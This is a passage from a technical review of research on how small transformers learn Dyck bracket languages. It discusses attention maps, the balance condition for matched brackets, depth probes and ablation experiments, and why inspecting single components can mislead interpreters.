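In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Javid Ebrahimi, Dhruv Gelda and Wei Zhang trained two versions of a two-layer transformer, with and without a start token. Both had four heads and vectors of 256 numbers. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with about as many weights (1.6 million). At every position, the network had to mark all legal next brackets, and a string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position. Training strings had 2 to 50 brackets.

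The table gives the percentage of correct strings among those with 102 to 126 brackets:

| Network | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without start token | 98.88 | 0.006 | 5.50 | 9.08 |
| Transformer with start token | 100.0 | 58.82 | 66.88 | 72.38 |
| LSTM without start token | 99.64 | 73.20 | 65.06 | 60.24 |
| LSTM with start token | 100.0 | 70.90 | 63.56 | 55.90 |

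On Dyck-2 strings of 76 to 100 brackets, the transformer scored 93.34% with the start token and 14.52% without it. (The 0.006 can't be a percentage from one test on 5,000 strings, because one correct string would give 0.02%, but the accuracy was clearly close to zero.) The 58.82% comes from a strict score. A network that was right at about 99.5% of positions would score about 58.82% if errors at different positions were independent.

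The appendix suggests why the start token helped. Opening brackets of the same type entered the first layer as identical vectors, with no position information, and attention in that layer was almost uniform. Without a start token, a head that attends uniformly outputs depth divided by position, which is 1 at every bracket of "(((". Almost all the vectors that reached the second layer for "((()))" pointed in the same direction when there was no start token. With the start token they differed, and the vector at the last closing bracket resembled the one at the start token. Both positions have depth 0, so a search by depth would pair them, as in the generator that Yao and colleagues constructed a year later.

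Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared attention in the second layer with a stack. For each closing bracket that left others open, they checked whether at least one head gave its highest weight to the last bracket still open. If this held throughout a string, they called the network's attention compatible with a stack. When the network was given a start token, its attention was compatible on all strings of the training lengths and largely compatible on longer ones. Between lengths 50 and 100, compatibility and accuracy correlated at roughly 0.9 or more.

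That correlation is weak evidence that stack-like attention produced the correct answers, because any two quantities that fall as strings get longer will correlate. The measure is also lenient, since a different head may attend to the correct position at each bracket, and the highest attention weight can still be a small share of the total.

On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 brackets, the network without a start token had close to perfect accuracy but almost zero compatibility. It therefore solved the task at those lengths without stack-like attention. Most of the networks that Wen and colleagues trained later did the same.

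### Uniform attention on shuffled brackets

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked in trained networks for a head that outputs depth divided by position, as in their own construction. With two bracket types, the construction accepts "([)]". Accepting this string is wrong for Dyck-2 but correct for Shuffle-2, where each bracket type must balance by itself but the two types may overlap.

The researchers trained networks on 27 languages, usually with 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The networks had at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 numbers. For each language, the researchers tried about 162 combinations of settings and averaged the five highest accuracies, so the results describe well-tuned networks rather than typical training runs. As in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, a string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

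One layer with one head was enough for Shuffle-2, but position encodings reduced accuracy. On strings of 101 to 150 brackets, networks with only a causal mask scored 93.0%. Those with absolute position encodings scored 63.3%, and those with relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens, scored 3.8%. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because longer strings involved some encodings that were absent from training.

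The smallest network that generalized well had nearly uniform attention, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Individual entries of the attention output had a correlation of 0.99 with the depth of one bracket type divided by the position.

These observations are not independent, because uniform attention over such values automatically produces that ratio. They still tell us a lot about a network with one layer and one head, because all information about earlier brackets passes through that head. The MLP therefore receives only averages and must compute its answer from counts divided by length.

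A network trained on Boolean expressions matched the construction less closely. The construction gives an operator with one argument the value 0 and one with three arguments the value 2. In the trained network, the value for a three-argument operator was almost three times the value for a one-argument operator, as if values were proportional to the number of arguments. This works equally well, since adding 1 to every value adds 1 to the average. Such shifts don't affect correlation, so a correlation of 0.99 can show that a network computes the expected quantity but not that it has the expected weights.

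### Languages on which the networks failed

In Reset-Dyck-1, a symbol # cancels everything before it, so "(#()" is valid and "#(()" is not. A one-layer transformer without position encodings gives both strings the same output, because they contain the same symbols in a different order and end in the same one. When trained, one-layer networks of this kind reached 45.1% accuracy on strings of the training lengths, while two-layer networks reached 100% on those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings.

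The LSTMs scored 100% on all the languages in the next table, at both ranges of length. The transformers did much worse (figures are percentages of correct strings):

| Language | Mask only, training lengths | Mask only, longer | Position encodings, training lengths | Position encodings, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,2) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 36.9 | 15.6 | 90.2 | 3.3 |
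| Dyck-(1,12) | 16.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 22.0 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Even number of a's, no other symbol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The poor results on bounded languages are surprising, since similar networks with only a mask scored 100% on unbounded Dyck-1 at up to three times the training length. Networks with only a mask fail on bounded languages because of the depth limit. They compute the same output after "(" and after "((", because every position averages over identical vectors. In Dyck-(1,2), another opening bracket is legal after "(" but illegal after "((", so these networks fail on every string that begins with "((".

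Bhattamishra and colleagues proposed that transformers generalize only on the simplest star-free languages. But their argument about "((" assumes no start token. With a start token, the first layer can compare the bracket depth with any fixed limit, so the failure they describe comes from the design of their networks, not from transformers in general.

### Bounded languages with several bracket types

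Yao and colleagues had more success on bounded languages. Their main test was Dyck-(8,10), with training strings of up to 700 symbols and test strings of 701 to 1400. They trained networks with one to ten layers, one head and vectors of 30 numbers, and ran each setting three times. At the training lengths, all networks with at least two layers were nearly perfect, whether they used sine and cosine encodings, learned position embeddings or a single number for the position. On longer strings, only those with the single number stayed nearly perfect.

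That number was i/6000 for every string, rather than the i/n used in their constructions. It also had its own entry in the vector, whereas the researchers added the other encodings to the token embeddings. Either difference could explain why this encoding worked better.

The score also covers only part of the task. It measures whether the network, given that the next symbol is a closing bracket, assigns more than 80% of the probability to the correct type, so every network would score 100% if there were only one bracket type. It doesn't test whether the network rules out opening brackets at the maximum depth, which is where the networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues failed.

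Scoring single brackets is also more lenient than scoring whole strings. If errors were independent, a network that predicted 99.9% of closing brackets correctly would predict every one correctly in only about 61% of strings with 500 closing brackets. The "near-perfect" accuracy in this study and the 58.82% in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues may therefore reflect a smaller difference in performance than they appear to.

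Yao and colleagues also compared two-layer transformers with one-layer LSTMs to test their theory that transformers need less memory per token. On the longer Dyck-(8,10) strings, transformers passed 90% accuracy with 20 numbers per layer and 95% with 30, while LSTMs needed 40 and 50. Counting both transformer layers, however, the two designs each used 40 numbers to pass 90%, and the transformers used 60 to pass 95%, compared with 50 for the LSTMs.

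A wider comparison fits the theory better. It covered 16 languages, with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, 5, 10 or 15. Transformers scored above 99.9% at the training lengths and above 94% on longer strings in every language. LSTMs fell below 80% on Dyck-(32,15), Dyck-(128,10) and Dyck-(128,15). These are the only languages where D·log₂ k, the number of bits in a full stack, exceeds 50, the largest vector size in the comparison. The theory predicts that an LSTM's memory must grow in proportion to this number, but it doesn't give the constant, so the exact match could be partly luck.

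### What longer strings can rule out

A network can reach high accuracy at the training lengths with a method that works only at those lengths. For example, on the language of an even number of a's, networks with position encodings scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% on longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues suspected that these networks had memorized which position encodings belong to even positions. They trained new networks without the residual connections, which carry the encodings past the attention layer, and accuracy at the training lengths dropped to 1.3%.

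Success on longer strings rules out this kind of memorization, but several algorithms remain possible. The two-layer networks that Yao and colleagues trained on Dyck-(8,10) had too few layers to match pairs from the inside out. They could have used depth to find the last open bracket or kept a separate count for each level, and both methods would give the same correct answers on every test string.

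Failure on longer strings is also hard to interpret because it may come from a detail of the architecture. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), two-layer transformers generalized better to longer bounded Dyck strings when they applied normalization after part of the layer as well as before it.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, varied the architecture more widely. For each task, they trained 135 networks, covering three network sizes and nine position encodings. They trained the networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. A task passed if a single network got more than 90% of whole sequences right at every input size. Unbounded Dyck-1 passed, but the bounded versions of Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 did not, although a four-layer transformer learned both when training and test inputs had the same size. This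 agrees with the contrast Bhattamishra and colleagues found between Dyck-1 and its bounded versions. It also suggests that the near-perfect results of Yao and colleagues depend on their position encoding, their score or both.

### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows the weights αᵢⱼ, but a head's output also depends on the values vⱼ. Two heads with uniform attention have identical maps even if one computes depth divided by position and the other computes the share of square brackets. A head can also put all its weight on the last open bracket and copy nothing about that bracket's type.

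Maps of later layers are even harder to interpret. By the second layer, the vector at a bracket's position already includes information from earlier positions, so attention to that position doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses the bracket itself. The MLP may also not use the head's output. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the third of four heads has the stack-like pattern. They would have had to remove that head and measure the accuracy again to find out whether the predictions depended on it.

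Bhattamishra and colleagues inspected the values as well as the weights, in a network so small that the information had few other routes through it. Their evidence for counting by averages is therefore stronger than the other study's evidence for a stack. However, they didn't change a count inside the network to see whether the predicted brackets also changed.

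## The set of all networks that solve a bounded Dyck language

Studies of individual networks can't show whether a bracket task requires a particular attention pattern. Wen and colleagues therefore asked what all the networks that solve a bounded Dyck language have in common. They proved that, within a restricted class of two-layer transformers, every perfect network makes matched pairs of brackets cancel out. This requirement, called the balance condition, places few limits on the attention pattern. They conclude that "myopic" methods, which inspect one attention pattern or one weight matrix at a time, can mislead researchers about the algorithm a transformer uses.

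### A first layer that supplies only type and depth

The theorem assumes what Wen and colleagues call a minimal first layer, whose output at each bracket depends only on the kind of bracket and its depth. The idea comes from Yao and colleagues' generator, whose first layer computes depth. In Dyck-(2,4), opening brackets have depths 1 to 4 and closing brackets have depths 0 to 3. There are two types of each, so the second layer receives only 16 different vectors, plus one for the start token.

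The network predicts the next bracket in random strings. It counts as optimal if it reaches the lowest possible loss, which means its predicted probabilities equal the true ones after every prefix, however long.

The proof also depends on where the networks apply layer normalization. They rescale the output of attention before the residual connection adds the current token's vector, and they do so without adding a small constant to the variance. A very weak signal therefore reaches the MLP at full strength if nothing stronger accompanies it. Standard designs instead normalize either the input to attention or the sum after the residual connection.

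### Why matched pairs have to cancel

The argument resembles the pumping lemma, which says that every long enough string in a regular language has a section that can be repeated any number of times, and the string will still be in the language. In a Dyck language, a matched pair is such a section.

Take the prefix "[()()…()", with m inner pairs. Apart from the common factor in softmax, which normalization removes, the second layer's attention output at the last bracket is

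h = start + outer + m · (open + close)

where "start" and "outer" are the contributions of the start token and the first bracket, and "open" and "close" are those of an inner "(" and an inner ")". All the inner pairs contribute the same amount, because the first layer gives them the same vectors.

Now replace the outer "[" with "(". Only the term "outer" changes, but the next closing bracket must be ")" instead of "]". If open + close is not zero, the last term grows with m and swamps the others. After normalization, both prefixes then produce almost the same vector, and the MLP can't give them different predictions. An optimal network therefore needs

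open + close = 0

apart from any component that normalization removes when it subtracts the mean. Longer strings of the same kind extend this requirement to pairs at every depth, and to every closing bracket after which another bracket remains open. No such requirement arises at an opening bracket, because that bracket is itself the next one to close and the residual connection supplies its type.

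Wen and colleagues state the theorem as a condition on attention scores, which follows from the cancellation. Written out, the sum of the two contributions is

exp(s_open) · v_open + exp(s_close) · v_close = 0

The two values must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. The values don't depend on which position is attending, so the ratio can't either. The difference s_open − s_close is therefore the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. With keys k and the queries q and q′ of any two such closing brackets, this means

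(k_open − k_close) · (q − q′) = 0

This is a weak constraint. A head may give "(" ten times as much attention as ")" if the value vector at ")" is ten times as long. It may also favour some depths over others, because the condition relates only the two brackets in a pair. One network could attend mostly to the outermost brackets and another to the deepest ones, and both could make perfect predictions.

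Almost any attention pattern that meets the condition can be part of a solution. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, the value matrix can map each of them to any value, including values that cancel within each matched pair of brackets. Then only the start token and the brackets still open affect the result. Dyck-(2,4) has only 31 possible stacks, so a large enough MLP can learn the right prediction for each one.

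Wen and colleagues describe this freedom with the phrase "nearly randomized". Their theorem compares different networks, each with values and an MLP that suit its own attention. Scrambling the attention of a finished network would usually ruin its predictions, because its values and MLP fit its old attention weights. The phrase is easy to misread on this point, and *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) summarizes the finding as showing that the attention module can be nearly random without affecting performance.

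The minimal first layer also excludes some solutions. In "()(()", the first and third brackets are both "(" at depth 1, so the second layer receives identical vectors for them and must give them equal attention, although only the third is still open. Strictly stack-like attention is therefore impossible on such strings, whatever the second layer's weights are. Yao and colleagues' generator separates the two brackets with its position term, which a minimal first layer doesn't pass on. The theorem thus describes all the second layers that work with a minimal first layer, but not all the transformers that solve the task.

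### Uniform attention for several bracket types

The simplest way to meet the balance condition is to give every position the same attention weight. A matched pair then cancels if its two values are exact opposites. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate a bounded Dyck language with several bracket types at any length. The transformer needs a causal mask and a start token but no position embeddings.

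The first layer computes depth by averaging, as in the hand-written algorithms above, and its MLP produces a separate vector for each combination of bracket and depth. The second layer's values have one entry for each bracket type at each level of nesting. An opening bracket adds 1 to its entry, and the closing bracket that matches it subtracts 1. For "[()" with a maximum depth of 2, the values are:

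| Bracket | Depth | Square, level 1 | Round, level 1 | Square, level 2 | Round, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inner pair cancels, and "[" remains. Averaging over four tokens, including the start token, reduces its contribution from 1 to 1/4. In "[()()()" it would be 1/8, but the start token's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so normalization gives the MLP the same vector in both cases. The MLP also receives the current bracket's depth, here 1, through the residual connection. It therefore reads the entries for level 1 and predicts "]" as the only legal closing bracket.

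The start token has its own entry, which keeps the sum from being zero when every bracket has closed. Normalization can't rescale a zero sum.

These entries are the same counts that the C-RASP program for bounded Dyck languages keeps for each level. None of them would be visible in an attention map, because the map would show the same uniform weights as one for the Dyck-1 recognizer.

### How exact the cancellation has to be

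Perfect cancellation is necessary only if strings can be arbitrarily long. With a maximum length, a small imbalance does no harm. Suppose the outer bracket's contribution is r₁ in one prefix and r₂ in the other, and each inner pair leaves behind an imbalance b instead of zero. After m pairs, once the accumulated imbalance m|b| outweighs the other contributions, the normalized vectors for the two prefixes differ by roughly

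|r₁ − r₂| / (m · |b|)

Suppose the predictions must differ by at least δ and the MLP magnifies differences by a factor of at most K. Then |b| can be at most about

K · |r₁ − r₂| / (δ · m)

A string of length N has room for about N/2 inner pairs, so the permitted imbalance falls in proportion to 1/N. Wen and colleagues prove a more detailed version of this bound for networks that come close to the lowest loss without reaching it. The limit is looser if the weights allow a larger K.

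Suppose each inner pair leaves behind 2% of the outer bracket's contribution. A string of 26 brackets has room for 12 pairs inside an outer pair. Together they leave behind 24%, and the MLP can still recognize the outer bracket. A string of 500 brackets has room for 249 inner pairs, which leave behind almost five times the outer bracket's contribution. A network can therefore do very well at the training lengths and fail on longer strings, even though it uses the same method on both.

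The theorem depends on the normalization it uses. In standard designs, the current token's vector keeps its size while the outer bracket's share of the attention output shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whether or not the inner pairs cancel. The pumping argument therefore doesn't distinguish balanced networks in the same way, and the exact theorem doesn't carry over directly to the usual architecture. Cancellation may still make the signal easier to read at moderate lengths.

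### What a single weight matrix can reveal

The balance condition concerns attention patterns. Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about weight matrices that applies to transformers in general. They show that, for any transformer, a much larger one with random weights can very probably be pruned to approximate it, where pruning means setting individual entries of the weight matrices to zero. The larger transformer uses four layers for each original layer, and its required size grows only polynomially with the size of the original.

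The proof resembles repeatedly applying results on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains smaller networks that work well. Pruning removes some of the random weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If four parallel paths contribute 0.9, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, keeping the last two gives a total of 0.7, as does keeping 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. With enough random paths, for each weight the target network needs, some selection has a total close to it.

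Two transformers can therefore compute different functions even though any single component looks the same in both after pruning, so you can't tell which function a network computes by examining only one pruned component.

The theorem is an existence result. It rules out a general guarantee that the whole function can be read from one matrix, but it doesn't show how often inspecting one matrix of a trained network would be misleading. The networks in the proof have random weights and far more layers than they need, whereas training adjusts all the matrices together and may leave clearer traces of the function in each one.

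### How much trained networks differ

To test whether training produces such varied solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. The networks reached at least 97% accuracy. They then compared the second layer's attention across 40 random starting points (seeds). To measure variation, they summed the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same input and averaged this sum over the pairs of networks.

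| Networks compared | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Trained, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Trained, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained, with a fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

The first two figures are about four fifths of the random value, so knowing where a bright spot appears in one network's attention map is little help in predicting where it will appear in another's. Position encoding made hardly any difference. A researcher who studied only one of these networks could easily mistake an accident of its starting weights for a general feature of the algorithm.

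Random patterns tend to spread their weight over many positions, so the squared differences between them are small and the random value is low. Two heads that put all their weight on different brackets would have a squared difference of 2 at a single position, so a total of 2.20 over a whole string doesn't mean that the networks attended to entirely different brackets throughout.

The last row is harder to reconcile with a broad claim about variety. The theorem proves that many attention patterns are possible with a fixed minimal first layer, yet the trained networks' patterns were mostly similar in that setting. Training seems to have produced only a small part of the possible range. When the first layer could also vary, each second layer received different vectors, which may explain much of the variation in the first two rows.

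In their conference presentation, Wen and colleagues show accurate networks with fixed first layers whose attention patterns differ from one another and aren't stack-like. The average of 0.24 therefore doesn't hold for every choice of first-layer vectors and training settings.

### Balance and longer strings

If imbalance accumulates with every matched pair, less balanced networks should do worse on long strings. Wen and colleagues tested this on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, more than 14 times the training length. They used networks with a fixed minimal first layer, which let them calculate directly how far each network violated the balance condition. Standard training often left large violations, and networks with larger violations tended to be less accurate on the long strings.

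They then added a contrastive penalty to the training loss. Brackets that have already cancelled shouldn't affect later predictions, so the penalty raises the loss if a network's internal result changes when the completed brackets before it change. This reduced the violations and substantially improved accuracy on long strings.

The penalty experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the imbalance themselves. But it doesn't prove that better balance in the attention layer caused all of the improvement. The penalty trains a network to ignore completed brackets, which would help with long strings whatever mechanism the network used. Wen and colleagues also tested Dyck prefixes, which can end with brackets still open, and did not find the predicted correlation between balance and accuracy at greater lengths.

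In their study of small transformers, Huang and colleagues note the same trade-off, that unbalanced attention can be enough for a bounded Dyck language but may eventually hurt length generalization when inputs can grow without limit.

### Networks that learned stack-like attention

The variety that Wen and colleagues found doesn't appear in every experiment. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) also describes training two-layer, one-head transformers, but on Dyck-(20,10). The models used vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers and were trained on 10,000 strings for 500,000 steps. The paper reports accuracy between 98.2% and 100% for closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

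These networks had clearly stack-like attention. In those with vectors of 64 numbers, the second layer put about 98% to 99.7% of its attention weight on the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the networks needed this attention. On harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of up to 18, they blocked attention from each closing bracket to the top of the stack. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by only 1.4 points. They describe the pattern as stable across seeds, although their appendix reports one seed with a different circuit.

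The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One possible reason is the size of the stack. With uniform attention, the head returns a sum to which every open bracket contributes, and the MLP has to extract the type of the last one. A full stack holds 4 bits in Dyck-(2,4) and about 43 in Dyck-(20,10). Stack-like attention copies just one bracket, so it may be easier to learn when there are many types and levels. Similarly, the histogram task has more than one solution, and the one that uses an inventory needs more room as the alphabet grows. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the number of types and levels.

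The networks Sharma and colleagues trained also used learned position embeddings, so their second layer could distinguish two brackets of the same type and depth. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attention patterns Wen and colleagues measured varied almost as much with position information as without it.

This result is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that a solution need not have a particular attention pattern. The result also shows that attention maps can sometimes indicate the right mechanism, although Sharma and colleagues needed the blocking test to establish this.

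### What the argument rules out

The proofs support the claim that attention patterns don't determine the function a network computes. Within the theorem's assumptions, networks with quite different attention can make identical predictions on every string. The proofs don't establish the separate claim that networks trained on the same task often have different attention patterns.

The experiments support the second claim for Dyck-(2,4), but they don't provide trained examples of the first. The networks largely agreed on strings like those in training, but many generalized imperfectly to longer ones. Two networks that answer differently on strings of length 400 compute different functions, which could explain some of the variation in their attention. That variation therefore doesn't necessarily show that one function can have many attention patterns.

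Wen and colleagues limit their criticism in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* to methods that look at one component in isolation. They state that their results don't refute analyses of a whole circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour. Their theorem suggests that such an analysis could check that the combined contribution of a matched pair is close to zero, since this must hold in every solution even though individual attention weights vary. This check requires both the attention weights and the values, which Bhattamishra and colleagues also examined together in their one-layer network.

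Larger models raise the same concern about single components. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that research on language models often analyses single heads without showing that they are representative, and examines whether the same heads appear when training starts from a different seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studies heads that attend to the previous token. In several language models, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but their location in the network varied considerably. A finding about a kind of head may therefore carry over to another training run even when a finding about a particular head does not.

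Examining the whole network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks without attention that compute simple Boolean functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and several algorithms passed tests of whether their steps corresponded causally to its internal values. This ambiguity arises within one network, while Wen and colleagues compare different networks that solve the same task. Even if an explanation of a bracket network predicts the effect of every intervention an experimenter tries, other explanations might too.

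## Probes and ablations that look for depth inside the network

Transformers trained on brackets can differ widely in which positions they attend to and still be accurate. Nesting depth may be a more stable target, because many of the hand-written algorithms compute it in the first layer, whatever the later layers do with it. Attention maps don't show depth, so researchers use probes to look for it in the vectors at each position.

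### How a depth probe works

An experimenter runs a trained network on many strings and saves the vector h at every position, together with the true depth there. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe then learns a matrix W and constants b so that the largest entry of

f(h) = Wh + b

marks the correct depth. The experimenter measures the probe's accuracy on new strings.

A probe's accuracy at predicting depth means little without a baseline. If half of all positions have depth 1, a probe that always predicts 1 is right half the time. A probe with several layers might also calculate depth itself from other information the network stores.

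An untrained network is another useful comparison. With small random weights, its attention is nearly uniform, so it already averages the brackets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that depth is easy to read from any vector that holds the bracket counts. A probe could therefore partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing about brackets.

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that depth can be read from the network's activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, an experimenter has to change or remove it and see whether the predictions change.

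### Counters in four languages

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Shuffle-k has k bracket types that balance independently, so one counter per type is enough. They treated each counter as the depth of a separate stack and trained probes to read that depth.

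Their network had only one layer, so they couldn't compare layers. They varied the size of the probe instead, from a linear one to one with six layers. The table gives some of their results for linear probes:

| Language | Stack | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% |

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on randomly altered depth labels. These values suggest that the vectors contain the counters, but they don't show how much more accurate the probe is than always guessing the most common depth. A selectivity of 85.8% means that the control probe was right at no more than 14.2% of positions. The constant guess would probably be right more often than that, because each stack is usually shallow when six share one string.

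Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn describe the representations they found as stack-like. In these languages, a stack holds only one type of bracket, so its size fully determines its contents. The probes therefore can't distinguish a network that maintains a stack from one that maintains a counter.

When several bracket types must nest correctly, the difference between depth and the full stack matters, because depth leaves out the types and order of the open brackets. In Jiang's example, "([" and "[(" have the same depth but different stacks. With two bracket types, a depth probe gives the same output for all 1,024 possible stacks at depth 10.

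### Removing the probe's direction

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn did not claim that their networks used the counters. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) set out to test whether networks use such counters. Singh trained one-layer networks with four heads and vectors of 64 numbers on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The networks had to mark every legal next bracket and reached perfect accuracy on validation strings.

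Singh then trained a linear depth probe for each stack and extracted the direction w to which the probe's matrix responds most strongly. With w scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces each final vector h with

h′ = h − α(w · h)w

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component of h along w, and smaller values remove part of it. On Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4, Shuffle-6 and Shuffle-8, the share of strings with correct predictions at every position fell to nearly zero as α rose. Accuracy at single positions fell less, since one error makes a whole string count as wrong. Removing random directions had no effect.

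Singh's experiment shows that the output layer depends on w. It edits only the final vector, after attention and the MLP have run, and passes it straight to the output layer. It therefore can't show how the network computed its answer or whether it used depth along the way. This evidence is too narrow to support Singh's conclusion that the stack representation is "causally necessary for the model's internal computation".

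The test also does not separate depth from the answer. As in Dyck-1, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is positive. Because the output layer is linear, zero and positive depth must already be linearly separable in the final vector. A depth probe will tend to find that same distinction. Removing it could ruin the predictions even if the vector encoded only whether each type's depth was positive, and not the exact depth.

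Depth also correlates with position, since every complete string starts and ends at depth zero, and these networks had position encodings. Singh did not test the direction of a position probe or check whether the depth probe still worked when position was held fixed. The control that removed random directions can't replace these tests, because a random direction has no particular relation to position or to the legality of a bracket, and removing one from a vector of 64 numbers takes away, on average, only 1/64 of its squared length. The control does show that the network doesn't break when just any direction is removed.

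### Information that survives the ablation

Singh also takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the network has no backup encoding of depth. But the output layer's weights are fixed, so the layer couldn't switch to a backup even if one existed. Jiang tested for backups by training a new probe after the ablation.

Jiang's networks had four layers and learned to output the current depth of bracket strings. A probe read depth from the transformer's first layer with 100% accuracy. When Jiang removed the probe's direction, the network lost close to a third of its accuracy on the task, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors again reached 100%. New probes also recovered the first probe's accuracy after Jiang removed every direction it used.

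Suppose, for example, that a network stores the same value y twice, as the vector (y, y), and that a probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y as well as before. If the network uses the first entry, its predictions fail even though y is still in the vector. If it uses the second, its predictions don't change even though they depend on y. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network needs y.

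A more thorough method trains a probe, removes its directions, trains another and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, so Jiang compared this with removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models fine-tuned for such tasks, the method reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to its original level, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some quantities that had looked unused when only one direction was removed turned out to matter. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so information stored in a more complicated form may remain.

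Jiang didn't examine Singh's networks. The refitting test would show whether their final vectors still contained information about depth after the ablation. It wouldn't separate depth from the correct answer, because the answer in that task is a fact about depth.

### Readable depth without an effect

Sharma and colleagues trained a probe to predict nesting depth in networks trained on Dyck languages with 20 to 40 bracket types. Removing the probe's direction from the networks had almost no effect. In the base network, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. On harder languages, the probe explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth, and removing its direction didn't lower accuracy on distant closing brackets.

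Both Singh and Sharma's group edited vectors after the last layer, so the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. In Shuffle-k, the answer depends on whether the depth is positive. Sharma and colleagues scored whether the network predicted the right type of closing bracket, which depends on the top of the stack. By the last layer, attention has already copied that type, so the network no longer needs depth to find it.

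Their ablation therefore came too late in the network to show whether depth had helped attention find the right bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed directions aligned with their probes from the queries and keys in the second layer. Attention to the top of the stack, normally about 98%, fell by 78 percentage points when they removed eight directions and by 89 points with 32. This suggests that the network used the information at an earlier stage. However, they report no matching test that removed random directions from the queries and keys. When they removed eight random directions from the final vectors, accuracy fell by about 49 points, whereas removing eight directions from a probe for distance in the bracket tree lowered it by 1.5 points.

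Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's vectors as combinations of a few features, can also find quantities that have no visible effect on the network's output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* describes a feature in a Dyck-2 network that becomes active above a certain depth. The researchers tested for a causal role in a different network, trained on arithmetic expressions in which operators come before their arguments. One of its features was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string. When they fixed this feature at high, zero and low values, the network still completed each of four sample strings with the required 4, 1, 2 or 8 expressions. The network may also have stored the count in other features.

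A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a vector is irrelevant. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. They copied the vector for one object from an image with two objects into the network's run on an image with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though probes read the count poorly there. In the last layers, probes read the count from such vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect.

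Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took one such model and removed features that a probe gave weight to. Removing features that the model also used changed up to 27% of its outputs, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

### From attention maps to a proved algorithm

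Researchers have also studied a network's internals to find an algorithm that they could then prove correct. *From Black Box to Bijection* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2025) trained transformers on the zeta map, a rule that turns each Dyck path into another of the same length. A Dyck path is a Dyck-1 string drawn as a path, with one kind of step for "(" and another for ")". Mathematicians study the zeta map because it links two formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family of polynomials that refine the count of Dyck paths.

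The usual description starts from a list of the depths just before each opening bracket, which is 0, 1, 1 for "(()())". For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, one scans this list from left to right and writes ")" for every k − 1 and "(" for every k. The three scans give "(", ")((" and "))", which join to form "()(())". The training data used a different convention, which reads this result backwards and swaps opening and closing brackets, giving "(())()".

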